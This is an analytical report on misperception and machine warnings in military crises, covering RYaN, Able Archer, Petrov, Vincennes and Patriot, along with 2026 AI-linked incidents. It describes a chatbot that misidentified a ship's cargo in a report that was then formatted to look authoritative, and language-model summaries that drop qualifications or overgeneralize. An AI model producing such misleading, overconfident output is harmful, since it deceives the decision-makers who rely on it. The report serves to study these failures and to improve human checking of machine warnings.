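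A list this long will always produce something alarming. If each of the 292 indicators looked abnormal in 5 percent of ordinary weeks, about 15 would look abnormal in a typical week. A large military exercise could set off many of them together, because it rehearses the steps of an attack. Nobody could weight the indicators from experience, because there had never been a Western nuclear strike to compare them with.

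The reporting rules made the problem worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said that stations had to pass on alarming information even if they did not believe it. Moscow could then read its own suspicions in reports from several capitals and mistake them for independent confirmation.

RYaN also had a computer model, a weighted index rather than machine learning. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a database of 40,000 military, political and economic factors. According to a 1990 report by a White House advisory board, the PFIAB, the model was supposed to measure the balance of strength and warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that a preemptive attack might be justified. It soon estimated that Soviet power would fall to 45 percent of American power by 1984. Even if accurate, this estimate measured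 what the United States could do and gave no evidence of what it planned to do. A leader who already expected an attack could easily confuse the two.

KGB officers understood part of the difficulty. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, by the East German spy chief Wolf (1984), records their discussion of it with East German colleagues in August 1984. A KGB general warned against being deceived by a large number of indicators. About a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, he said, so a decision to attack might set off few of the expected signs. He wanted the list cut to steps that an attacker could not avoid, and spies to concentrate on detecting the political decision itself. That was the right target, but detecting the decision required a source close to the leaders and could not be done by counting lit windows.

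### The dispute over Able Archer 83

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced moving from conventional to nuclear war. Jones and colleagues summarize the board's evidence that Soviet forces reacted: more than 36 intelligence flights, a halt to other flying from November 4 to 10, and helicopters moving nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger."

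Miles rejects the claim that war was near. He used archives from former Soviet allies and found that their intelligence services knew the exercise's script in advance and described it as routine. RYaN was still a research project, and its indicators were not settled. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, discussed domestic affairs at its first meeting after the exercise. By his account, Soviet forces ended their alert on November 9, the day the script moved to nuclear weapons, which would make no sense if they thought the script was cover for an attack. The board's dates for the halt in flying weaken this last point a little, since they suggest some precautions continued until the 10th.

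Much of the disagreement comes from confusing Soviet leaders' general fear of American intentions with a belief that this exercise was hiding an attack. There is good evidence for the general fear. According to a CIA study (1997), the Soviet alert probably reflected genuine fear and not propaganda, and the Soviet defense minister complained soon after the exercise that NATO's maneuvers were getting harder to distinguish from a real deployment. The evidence for the more specific belief is much weaker and depends heavily on Gordievsky, who remembered an urgent telegram that no historian has found. Miles's case has gaps too, because the KGB's main archives remain closed and former officials may have reasons to play down their fear. The National Security Archive, which takes the danger seriously, agrees that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

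American analysts had detected Soviet forces raising their readiness and had to decide why. An intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. Six years later, the board reviewed the same events with more evidence and judged that Soviet leaders had been afraid. It criticized analysts for assuming that because Americans knew the United States would not start a war, Soviet leaders must know it too.

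During the exercise, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to recommend raising American readiness. The board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed." An American alert would have added a real indicator to the false ones Soviet officers were already reporting.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar detected it correctly, but the rocket was larger than the research rockets Norway usually launched, and early in its flight it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Russia's warning system, which used no machine learning, alerted the leadership. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the radar track showed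 that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

Although a nuclear war was unlikely to start with a single rocket, planners had long worried that an attacker might first explode one warhead at high altitude to blind radars. Even a single launch could therefore be interpreted as the start of an attack. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was, and the use of the briefcase does not show that Yeltsin was close to ordering a launch.

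Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. A classifier trained on earlier research rockets might not have recognized this larger one. The notice would have helped far more, because it gave the flight's purpose. A warning center can feed such notices directly to its displays, but it must still check that the rocket follows the announced path, because an attacker could send a false notice.

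### How a misreading becomes a spiral

In each of these cases one side misread the other or came close to it. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, by the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), models what happens when the other side reacts. They define misperception more narrowly than most writers do, as an error in observing what an opponent did. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the opponent wants or can do. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the opponent has seen or how much it trusts you. They cite the US House speaker's 2022 visit to Taiwan, which most Americans thought was consistent with existing policy but China treated as a major escalation.

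In the model, each of two states can act peacefully or with hostility. A normal state prefers peace if the other is peaceful, but would rather be hostile than let itself be caught off guard. A "bad" state is always hostile. State A moves first, and State B's sensor misreads a peaceful act as hostile with probability π. For simplicity, it never misreads a hostile act as peaceful. If B thought beforehand that A was bad with probability m, then after a hostile reading the probability is

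m / (m + (1 − m) × π)

Suppose m is 5 percent. If the sensor misreads 20 percent of peaceful acts, a hostile reading raises the probability that the other state is hostile to 21 percent. If it misreads only 1 percent, the probability rises to 84 percent. Now suppose peace is worth 1 to a normal state, mutual hostility 0, striking a peaceful opponent 0.5, and being the only peaceful side −1. B should then respond with hostility if the probability is above one third, so it would ignore a hostile reading from the poor sensor and act on one from the good sensor. The good sensor makes far fewer mistakes, but B is more likely to act on them.

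Over many rounds, the outcome depends on whether A knows that B misread it. If A knows, it can excuse B's hostile response and keep acting peacefully until B reads it correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal states then always reach lasting peace. If A does not know, B's response looks like unprovoked aggression, and A retaliates. B learns nothing new from this, because even a normal state would have retaliated, so B stays as suspicious as it was after the first misreading. Under some conditions, two states that both want peace then stay in conflict permanently.

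### How soon a spiral is likely to begin

A simpler calculation leaves out beliefs altogether. Suppose two peaceful sides each read one act by the other in every round, and answer any act that looks hostile in kind. A spiral begins with the first misreading. With two readings a round, the chance that it has begun after n rounds is

1 − (1 − π)^(2n)

| Rounds | 1% of peaceful acts misread | 0.1% misread |
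|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 35 | 51% | 7% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 347 | 99.9% | 50% |

A tenfold improvement in the sensor delays the halfway point from 35 rounds to 347. The actual time depends on the length of a round. If two navies read each other's movements every hour, 35 rounds would take about a day and a half.

The calculation assumes that the error rate is constant and that misreadings are independent. In a real crisis, unfamiliar activity may raise the error rate just as people start checking the sensor more often. If errors cluster, perhaps because of a week of snow, the first one would come later on average but could be more convincing. The formula also treats every response alike. Answering a suspected patrol with another patrol may start a spiral without bringing war much closer.

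The result depends most on the assumption that each side responds to every hostile reading. If both sides instead wait for two hostile readings in a row, the halfway point at a 1 percent error rate moves from 35 rounds to about 3,500. The benefit shrinks if the same fault causes both readings. If half of all misreadings recur in the next round, the halfway point comes after about 140 rounds. Waiting also lets a real aggressor make one move without a response, so it suits a patrol boat that seems to be in the wrong place much better than a possible missile attack.

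Forgiveness can also come later, after a spiral has begun. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two sides that each remember only the other's latest act and do not know who started the trouble. As time passes, it becomes more likely that the conflict began by accident, so a hostile act reveals less about the opponent. Eventually one side tries a peaceful act, and if both are normal, trust returns until the next misreading.

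This makes better sensors less helpful than the simple formula suggests. With the payoffs used above and a 5 percent chance that the opponent is bad, under their equations a normal state tries peace again every 6 turns if sensors misread 1 percent of peaceful acts. If sensors misread 0.1 percent, it waits 55 turns, because an apparent attack is much stronger evidence of bad intent. The share of turns on which two normal states see hostility falls only from 3.4 percent to 2.8 percent, although misreadings are a tenth as common. Conflict between them disappears only as the error rate and the initial mistrust both approach zero.

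Communication can expose misreadings before anyone responds. If telephone calls between the two sides caught nine misreadings out of ten, a 1 percent error rate would have the same effect as 0.1 percent in the simple formula. But the caller has to be believed, and a state preparing to attack would also say that its launchers were on an exercise. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a similar problem with mediators who care only about peace. Such mediators would tell both sides not to fight whatever the facts were, so their assurances carry little information. An offer that a hostile state would be reluctant to make, such as letting observers visit the launchers, is more convincing than a call.

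### When a rival's machine makes the mistake

A government may not avert retaliation by explaining that a harmful act was an accident caused by its software. *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes a survey experiment in which American national security experts considered a scenario where a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops. The experts considered the accident more deserving of retaliation if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved, even though a machine's error is poor evidence of what its owner wanted.

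Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg infer that experts forgive machines less readily than people who make similar mistakes. The experts may have accepted that it was an accident but blamed the rival for using a weapon it could not control, in which case proof of a software fault would support their complaint. A survey answer is also much easier to give than an order to retaliate, and the scenario involved a weapon, not a classifier that misread a sensor. Still, the result is a reason not to count on forgiveness when explaining a machine's error to a rival, who may accept that nobody intended the deaths and want to strike back anyway.

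## Reporting a machine reading without losing its uncertainty

Commanders rarely see a classifier's raw output. Several people or programs rewrite a reading, usually to shorten it, before it reaches someone who can order a response. Qualifications are easy to cut because a sentence still makes sense without them.

### From "possible" to "confirmed"

Suppose a radar satellite images a snowy depot, and a classifier scores one object in the image 0.62 for "missile launcher," 0.24 for "fuel truck" and 0.14 for "crane." In the invented chain of reports that follows, nobody lies or exaggerates much.

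| Stage | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier output | Launcher 0.62, fuel truck 0.24, crane 0.14 | Nothing yet |
| Map display | "Possible launcher" | The score and the other labels |
| First agency's report | "Radar imagery shows a possible launcher at the depot" | The fact that a program chose the label |
| Second agency's report | "Reporting places a launcher at the depot" | The word "possible" and the type of sensor |
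| Daily summary | "Two agencies report a launcher at the depot" | The fact that both reports rest on one image |
| Briefing point | "Launcher confirmed" | Any sign that someone should check |

If the display uses the same words for every score above 0.6, readers can't tell a score of 0.62 from one of 0.98. The word "confirmed" in the briefing point comes from a different mistake, because its writer saw two agencies and assumed they were independent sources.

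Circular reporting occurs when a claim comes back to analysts by a second route and they take the repetition as support. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance of a launcher at the depot before the image arrived, and the classifier gives scores near 0.62 four times as often to launchers as to other vehicles. The image raises the chance to 50 percent. If a second agency then repeats the claim based on the same image, the chance is still 50 percent. An official who treats that report as new, equally strong evidence will estimate 80 percent, and will estimate 94 percent after treating a third report the same way.

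The best-known American case involved human sources, not machine learning. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. US defense intelligence circulated almost 100 reports of what he said. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that he had made up his account. The commission also described another defector, whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified as a fabricator in May 2002. The agency did not recall his earlier reports, and his claims still appeared in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

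### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship, using intelligence related to its cargo manifest. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, recounts that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite the answer in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work.

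The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and a third source said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper into the report," according to the CNN story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had produced the report with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

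Retellings soon changed the details of CNN's report. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst discovered that the report came from AI, whereas CNN credited officials with the discovery. The same article attributes the detail about the planes to "the two other sources," which implies four people rather than three. The summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo and omits the chatbot. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) describes preparations to board the ship as a near attack on it. All three retellings depend on CNN, so together they are no better evidence than CNN's report alone.

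CNN relied on four unnamed sources. One called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." The claim about war is that person's opinion. An armed boarding could have led to fighting with China, but nobody knows how the crew or Beijing would have responded. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions.

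Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to investigate both this case and the Minab school strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that their letter relied on press reports and offered no independent evidence. The senators wrote that no circulated intelligence report should contain AI-generated errors. No office could guarantee that, just as none could guarantee reports free of human error. A more practical rule would require someone to check a report's central claim against the original intelligence before anyone prepares an operation.

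The program was a language model reading documents, not a classifier reading sensor data, so the case does not show how often a classifier mistakes a fishing boat for a warship. It does show how the last steps of the process can fail. A guess became a formatted report, the report circulated, and armed forces began to move before anyone had looked closely at the evidence. Officials found the error fairly easily once they looked, which suggests that they should have looked earlier.

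Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, emphasizes that the model was under direct human supervision, but supervising a chatbot can mean little more than reading its answer. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes a Princeton study in which conversations with a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. An analyst who already suspects a ship may therefore become more certain after such a conversation without being better informed.

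### The school in Minab

The February 2026 strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab was a different kind of failure, in which old information looked current. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard base, in a building that American records still listed as a naval facility. Iran reported at least 168 dead, most of them schoolgirls, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). A United Nations mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

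The US government already had information that might have prevented the strike. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes an investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The imagery behind the target was seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. US procedure allows an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested one.

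AI's role in the strike is still disputed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in March that the people who compiled the target list were at fault. Former officials told him that the base had probably been on such a list for years, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

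By September there was more evidence against the software, or at least against how people used it. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarized American press reports that Pentagon investigators blamed the strike on an Iranian primary school on flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. Some staff at US Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the platform, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, those staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never promised to provide.

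EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. This is compatible with much of Albergotti's account, since people could have created the bad record years earlier and the software could then have put it forward without anyone noticing its age. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, omits most of the causes the article lists, including old intelligence and cuts to the office that worked to protect civilians. No published account shows that a classifier misread an image of the school. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

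### Words or numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who helped lead the office responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but an official who read the estimate had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

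American intelligence agencies now have a standard scale for probability terms, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, for example, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. "Possible" is not on the scale, so the map display in the depot example would give its readers no range.

A scale that defines probability words does little good if readers have to look it up. Wintle and colleagues tested this in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (2019), an online experiment with 924 people. Without a guide, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time. With the range in brackets right after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)," the match rose to 66 percent. That is a large gain for a few extra characters, though a third of interpretations were still wrong. A table that opened on a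 click and a note that appeared under the mouse pointer brought no substantial improvement.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This contradicts some analysts' worry that numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to take risks. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating. A number from a test record, where one exists, is therefore better than one an analyst has to make up.

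A report should also label each number it gives. A reader who sees "launcher, 62%" will naturally take it as the chance that a launcher is there. In the depot example, that chance was 50 percent, and 0.62 was only the classifier's score. The report should give both numbers, because the score is useful but would mislead readers on its own.

### Summaries by language models

Armed forces increasingly use language models to shorten reports, so it matters whether the models keep the qualifications. The best evidence comes from summaries of scientific research. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the ones the researchers had drawn, such as a result about the patients in one trial that became a statement about patients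 in general. Three of the models drew broader conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases. When model summaries were compared directly with summaries by people, the models' had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization. Telling the models to be accurate did not solve the problem.

Those models are well over a year old, and current ones may do better or worse. Intelligence reports are also shorter than scientific papers and often have a standard place to state doubts. The results still give a buyer good reason to test a model before trusting it with warnings.

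A model can also change a probability because of what it learned in training. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem and colleagues gave ten models statements in which a speaker expressed some doubt about a claim, and asked how probable the speaker thought the claim was. Most answered much as people did, but the models' answers depended more than people's on whether the claim was true. In an intelligence summary, a model that associates a depot with missiles might therefore treat "may be a launcher" as stronger than the analyst intended.

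Each time a report is summarized, it risks losing an important qualification. If a model drops the qualification 10 percent of the time, a report that passes through three summaries has a 27 percent chance of losing it, assuming the errors are independent. An office can measure the rate for its own model by having it summarize a few hundred old reports and having people mark every probability, date and alternative that disappeared or changed. They should also mark added doubts, since a model that turns "very likely" into "possible" could cause someone to ignore a real warning.

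The score, the date and the probability matter most, and copying them is safer than summarizing them. Software can copy them unchanged from one report to the next in separate fields, leaving the language model to write only the surrounding description.

### Keeping the evidence attached

The depot reading could have gone up the chain in this form:

> One radar satellite image (no. R-1187), taken March 3 at 06:10, shows an object at the depot. A classifier labeled it a missile launcher (score 0.62), with "fuel truck" second (0.24). Given the classifier's record in winter tests, there is a roughly even chance (45–55%) that it is a launcher. The analyst who examined the image could not tell what the object was. The image shows no escort vehicles. Cloud has prevented any clear photograph since March 1. A person wrote this report.

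This is longer than "launcher confirmed," but it takes less than a minute to read. A leader with little time could read the probability and the number of sources first, and a staff officer could keep the rest on the screen.

The original image must also stay attached, or at least be available to everyone who receives the report. In the ship case, officials found the error by going back to the evidence behind the report. Secrecy can make this difficult, because an agency may not want others to know which satellite took a picture or whose signals it intercepted. Giving each source an identification number solves part of the problem, because readers can see that two reports rest on the same source without learning what the source is.

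Staff or software can then count sources by counting different numbers. The count will sometimes be too high, because the same classifier may have labeled two images with different numbers, and one flaw in its training could make both labels wrong. The report should therefore also name the classifier and its version. If someone later finds that R-1187 shows a fuel truck, software can use the number to find every report and briefing point that used the image and notify their recipients, which did not happen with the Iraqi fabricator.

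The date needs special care because a label on a map looks the same after seven years. The display can show when someone last checked each site and change the label to "unverified" after a set time, which might be hours for a truck and a year for a building. This might have prompted someone to look at Minab again, but it would not have brought up the 2019 note, which was in a system that the target database could not search. The military would have to connect the database to that system to bring up the note.

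A report should separate what people looked for and did not find from what they could not look for. The missing escort vehicles are weak evidence against a launcher if such vehicles normally travel with one and the radar could have detected them, but the missing photographs are no evidence either way. The phrase "no other indicators" would cover both and might wrongly reassure the reader.

If analysts use language models to format nearly every report, nearly every report will be marked as machine-written and readers will stop noticing the mark. In the ship report, a chatbot drew a false conclusion about the cargo, and using AI to put the findings into a standard format helped that conclusion pass as reliable. A more useful mark would appear beside each conclusion that a model drew, with a link to the documents it used and the name of the person who checked them. Language models sometimes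 cite a real document that does not support the claim, so someone has to open the document and find the supporting passage. If nobody has done so, the mark should be "unchecked."

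## How people weigh a machine's warning

People can trust a machine's warning too much or too little, even when the report of it is well worded. Automation bias is relying on a machine's answer more than its record justifies. It can lead an officer to act on a wrong alert, which is an error of commission, or to overlook a threat because no alert came, which is an error of omission. In the second case, the threat may perhaps be clearly visible on a nearby radar screen. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's answer even though the machine has a better record than one's own.

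### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose a classifier tells launchers from trucks correctly 99 percent of the time, an officer 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 10.8 percent of the vehicles, and the classifier will be right in about 92 percent of those disagreements. An officer who always defers to the classifier will make far fewer mistakes than one who never does, but will catch none of its errors. To improve on the classifier, the officer has to recognize the other 8 percent of disagreements, which usually takes information the classifier lacks, such as news of a sensor fault.

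Practice with an accurate classifier makes its errors harder to catch. At 99 percent accuracy, an officer who reviews 20 readings a day sees an error about every five days. At 99.9 percent, an error appears about every 50 days, but each check takes as much effort as before. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automated help was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

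The more accurate classifier is still the better one to buy, even if officers catch fewer of its errors. An officer who catches none of the errors from a 99.9 percent accurate classifier lets through 1 in 1,000 readings, while an officer who catches half the errors from a 99 percent accurate classifier lets through 5. But the buyer of the more accurate classifier should not count on the officer to catch its remaining errors.

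### Experiments on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received advice and could change it. Horowitz and Kahn told participants that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

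People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent among those who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate background in it, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

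Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because some switches correct mistakes. Switching is also reasonable for someone who is guessing, and people got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right on average, when guessing would have produced about 50 percent. A more useful result is that, among people who did badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

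In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see that the advice was wrong.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
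| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates in the middle row adjust for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI, and trust in it. The 95 percent range is 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so the two ranges do not overlap.

Kahn and colleagues call the bottom row algorithm aversion, but it probably includes many people who agreed with the AI. Each cadet had five easier rounds with a 4 in 9 chance of AI advice in each, which makes about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer that matched the advice would then count as having rejected good advice. The same counting may understate the cadets' advantage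 in resisting bad advice. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, so they more often had a right answer that bad advice could change.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. The description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets had no way to know this, and officers who receive a vendor's claims about testing may be in the same position.

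The experiment cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. The academy selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier, in 2022. No lives depended on the answers, and the design could not detect errors of omission because people never had to notice something on their own when the AI gave no warning.

Evidence on serving officers is even thinner. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko, including a 2025 experiment in the US military, as showing that some military groups trust AI in principle but are cautious about how to use it. These stated attitudes may not match behavior, since an officer who favors close oversight in a survey may still approve every alert on a night shift.

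### A false warning in a nuclear scenario

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes a smaller experiment, from an undergraduate thesis, in which 113 people played through five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

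In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a strike.

| Group | Struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

The percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, so they amount to 3, 11 and 4 strikes. Two-thirds of the participants had no significant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human, so participants may have been deferring to any confident adviser. Even so, they trusted the reliable AI on very little evidence, since a system that is right only 60 percent of the time has about a 13 percent chance of being right in four crises in a row.

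### Petrov and the satellite alarm of 1983

Neither always trusting the human nor always trusting the machine would have worked in all three of the best-documented real cases, none of which involved machine learning. People who argue for trusting the human usually cite Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of a Soviet satellite warning center shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983. The system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the sunlight that set off the alarm came from clouds above a missile base in Montana, which lay almost exactly in line with the sun and the satellite.

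Petrov reported a malfunction. In interviews he gave several reasons for doubting the alarm, some better than others. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not five missiles. This argument was strong but not conclusive, since an attacker might fire a few missiles first to blind radars. He also knew the equipment. According to a Chatham House study, the system had been in service for only about a year, 12 of its satellites had already failed, and Petrov had spent weeks debugging its main computer.

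Stanislav Petrov became more suspicious of the warning because the system rated its reliability as "highest." He told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that each warning had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under the conditions that night. Only someone who knew the system well could have treated the high rating as a reason for doubt.

His weakest reason was that radar had not confirmed the launches. Soviet radars could give about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so radar would have shown nothing at first even in a real attack.

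Petrov said 30 years later that he had thought the odds of a real attack were 50-50. If so, he reported a malfunction with much more certainty than he had. A report of even odds would have been more accurate, but it would have gone to leaders who already feared an attack. His decision turned out well, but the same decision during a real attack would have left the Soviet leadership much less time to respond. The decision also depended on who was on duty, and Petrov was covering for a sick colleague.

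Petrov may not have been the only safeguard. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, who seem to have been calling him for information. Soviet procedures also let leaders wait for confirmation of an attack, so a different officer might have made the night much more dangerous without starting a war.

### The *Vincennes* in 1988

The American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian small boats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Iranian airliner, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later, the ship fired on the airliner and shot it down. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the data tapes of Aegis, the ship's combat system.

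Early on, a crew member queried the plane's identification signal and received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. His equipment was probably still set to the area of the airfield, where it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the crew kept calling it that even though one officer suggested it might be an airliner. Near the end, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the plane was descending toward the ship, although his console showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking his own console, which also showed a climb. He told investigators that he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him.

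A medical team attributed the petty officer's reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment." Convinced that he was watching an attack, he may have rejected data that did not fit. Three other crew members also believed the plane was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

The investigation contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who present the case as algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner but the crew rejected this. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but people had to work out what the plane was. In his endorsement of the investigation's findings, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew trusted the stray military code too much and then ignored the correct altitude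 reading.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe thought it probably hadn't settled the captain's decision, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The captain had under a minute to decide, and his large screens could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended looking at ways for the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

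### The Patriot losses of 2003

Operators of the American Patriot air-defense system made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless a person stops it. One battery shot down a British Tornado that the software had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Another Patriot missile later destroyed a US Navy F-18, and the two shootdowns killed three airmen in total.

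The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. The Board thought this suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had become less skilled at keeping track of aircraft because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

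Patriot was extremely accurate as a share of its chances to make a mistake. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and they shot down two. The system was still dangerous by the measure that mattered to pilots, the share of its engagements that were friendly-fire incidents, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put at 18 percent.

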